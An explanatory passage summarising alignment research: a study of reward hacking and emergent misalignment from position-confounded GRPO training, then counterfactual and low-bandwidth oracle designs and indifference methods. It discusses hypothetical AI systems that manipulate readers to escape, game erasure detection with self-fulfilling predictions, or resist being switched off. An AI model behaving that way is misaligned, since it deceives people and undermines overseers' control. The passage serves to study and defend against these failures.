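Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a version of the coin experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them with GRPO. The correct answer was always option A, so every reward was accurate. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

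A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, about what guessing would score. When trained on shuffled answers, the same model got 67 per cent right. The larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose A 94 per cent of the time, so size didn't reliably prevent the failure.

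Many of the models could still do the maths. In one problem, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. A judge model found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in about 66 per cent of that model's answers, compared with 6 per cent after training on shuffled options. A stricter check that compared only numbers found this mismatch in 19 per cent. In these cases the habit had overridden the model's knowledge. The same failure would be worrying in an advisor that knows what happens to ancient woods.

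The habit of choosing A also spread to questions unlike any in training. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent. Mishra and colleagues then asked the model for help choosing a career, with "Earning money by killing people" as option A and honest work as option B. The model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts, but never when they swapped the options.

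Swapping the order shows that the model had learned a habit about position, which guided its choices in cases that maths training hadn't covered. We might have concluded from the original order alone that maths training had given the model violent aims. Similarly, an advisor whose best scores on bare plots came from clearing the ground before planting might clear an ancient wood out of the same habit, without having a real preference for clearing woods.

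Mishra and colleagues also tried to undo the habit with 200 more training steps on shuffled maths questions. This restored some models' performance on maths but worked less well on other questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose killing 70 per cent of the time, and in two of its three training runs it still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general questions. A developer who checked only maths scores could conclude too early that a model had recovered.

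The experiment used small models, one extreme confound and a single career question, so we can't tell from it how often this happens in practice. Mishra and colleagues compare it with 2025 studies by Betley and colleagues and by MacDiarmid and colleagues on *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs. Their case is unusual because the training contained no wrong or harmful answers.

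Language models have one advantage over the coin agents, because developers can influence their bias through text. Training on written values can change how a model extends the same examples to new topics. But developers usually train a model in more than one stage, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers know comparatively little about how successive stages affect what an agent does in new environments.

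### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads it

The gap in training was a problem in all of these experiments, but *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes creating one on purpose. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to make predictions that come true because it made them, and a sufficiently capable one might manipulate its readers into releasing it.

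Their *counterfactual oracle* removes this incentive. After the oracle answers, a random event called an *erasure* sometimes hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome, scores the answer and gives the oracle its reward. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read the answer. The consequences of reading therefore fall outside the incentivised episode. Writing F for the quantity in question and o for the oracle's answer, one suitable reward is

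R = −(F − o)² if there is an erasure, and R = 0 otherwise

The oracle's best answer is the average value of F *when nobody reads the answer*. The oracle gets no reward for escaping, because it can only influence people in episodes where its reward is already fixed at zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When investors read a prediction, they reacted to it, and the profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and once investors read this, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle trained to make its published predictions accurate would instead predict 10.5, which would be correct only because investors reacted to it (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5).

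The network's error fell to zero for answers that were erased before anyone read them, but not for published ones. Once the network had learned what companies earn when nobody reads its predictions, every company whose prediction was published earned 30 per cent more than predicted.

### What happens when someone does read the answer

Suppose the chance of erasure is 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 questions, about 100 answers earn a reward that depends on their content. The other 9,900 or so are the only answers anybody uses, but they earn zero whatever they contain, so they provide no information in training about what makes a good published answer.

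That doesn't matter if the oracle can't tell, when it answers, whether there will be an erasure, because it then has to give the same answer in both cases. An oracle that predicted 10.5 would lose about 20 points whenever an erasure revealed the true figure of 6, and training would correct it.

But suppose the oracle can tell when its answer will be erased, for example because the question format is different on test days. It could then learn to predict 6 when nobody will read the answer and 10.5 when people will, and it would earn exactly as much as an honest oracle. Training would leave the reward for published answers undetermined, as it did for the ancient wood. The random draw should therefore come after the answer, and nothing the oracle observes should predict the draw.

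The choice of questions can also prevent training from distinguishing between two goals. If all 100 scored questions were about the weather, which forecasts don't affect, then "predict what will happen" and "predict what would happen if nobody read this" would lead to the same rewards. The goals would first lead to different answers on a question about profits. With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, the agency might ask quite a few such questions before one was scored.

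The design gives protection against manipulation that doesn't depend on the oracle being weak, which is a lot to get from a simple change to the reward. It has several costs:

- Learning is slow, because only about one answer in a hundred is scored, and the operators lose those answers entirely, even if they needed them.
- The answers describe a world in which nobody read them. That is useful for warnings, since people want to know about a disaster that will happen if nobody acts, but less useful for predicting the effects of an announcement.
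- Someone has to be able to measure the outcome. To ask whether a treatment works, the operators must actually try the treatment after an erasure.
- The automatic scoring must be safe from manipulation, and the operators can't put an erased question to a second oracle. The first might otherwise predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The delay remains as well, so a question about the forest in fifty years would still go unscored until then.

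Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which picks from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. People read every answer, so the oracle can get feedback on all of them, but its predictions can again be self-fulfilling. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes keeping the counterfactual design but erasing answers only in the oracle's planning model. The operators then never lose a real answer, but the oracle's predictions depend on how well that model describes a world the oracle never observes.

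### Indifference in planners and in trained networks

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a family of designs that includes the counterfactual oracle. These designs change an agent's rewards so that it has no reason to influence some event. The paper distinguishes three aims for them.

*Effective disbelief* makes an agent behave as if an event could never happen, by giving it a constant reward whenever the event happens. An agent whose reward is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that is certain of tails. This works only if the agent can't affect the probability of the event. For the oracle, the event is someone reading the answer.

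*Event-dependent rewards* let an event determine what the agent should do without giving the agent an incentive to cause it. In the paper's example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at a concert, and it later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. It gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. One remedy is to base the drinks reward on whether a person *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity, so that handing out extra wristbands doesn't increase the robot's reward.

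*Seamless transition* lets developers switch an agent from one reward function to another. When they do, the agent receives a reward equal to what it would have expected without the switch, so it has no reason to resist the change or prepare for it.

The proofs assume an agent that knows how its world works and picks the plan with the highest expected reward. A constant reward makes such an agent indifferent, but it gives a trained network no useful feedback, so the network's behaviour depends on what it learned elsewhere. For example, developers might give the advisor a constant reward whenever someone moves to switch it off. A perfect planner with that reward would have no reason to interfere. The advisor might accept the switch-off, or it might keep going because it has learned to finish every plan it starts.

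Developers can at least check for one such failure by having an automatic system compare the 100 erased answers with the 9,900 published ones. Because erasures are random, an oracle that can't detect them should give similar answers to similar questions whether or not anyone reads the answers. A clear difference would show that the oracle could detect erasures. A match would be weaker evidence that it couldn't, since an oracle might behave differently only on a few important questions, and the 100 erased answers could easily include none of those.
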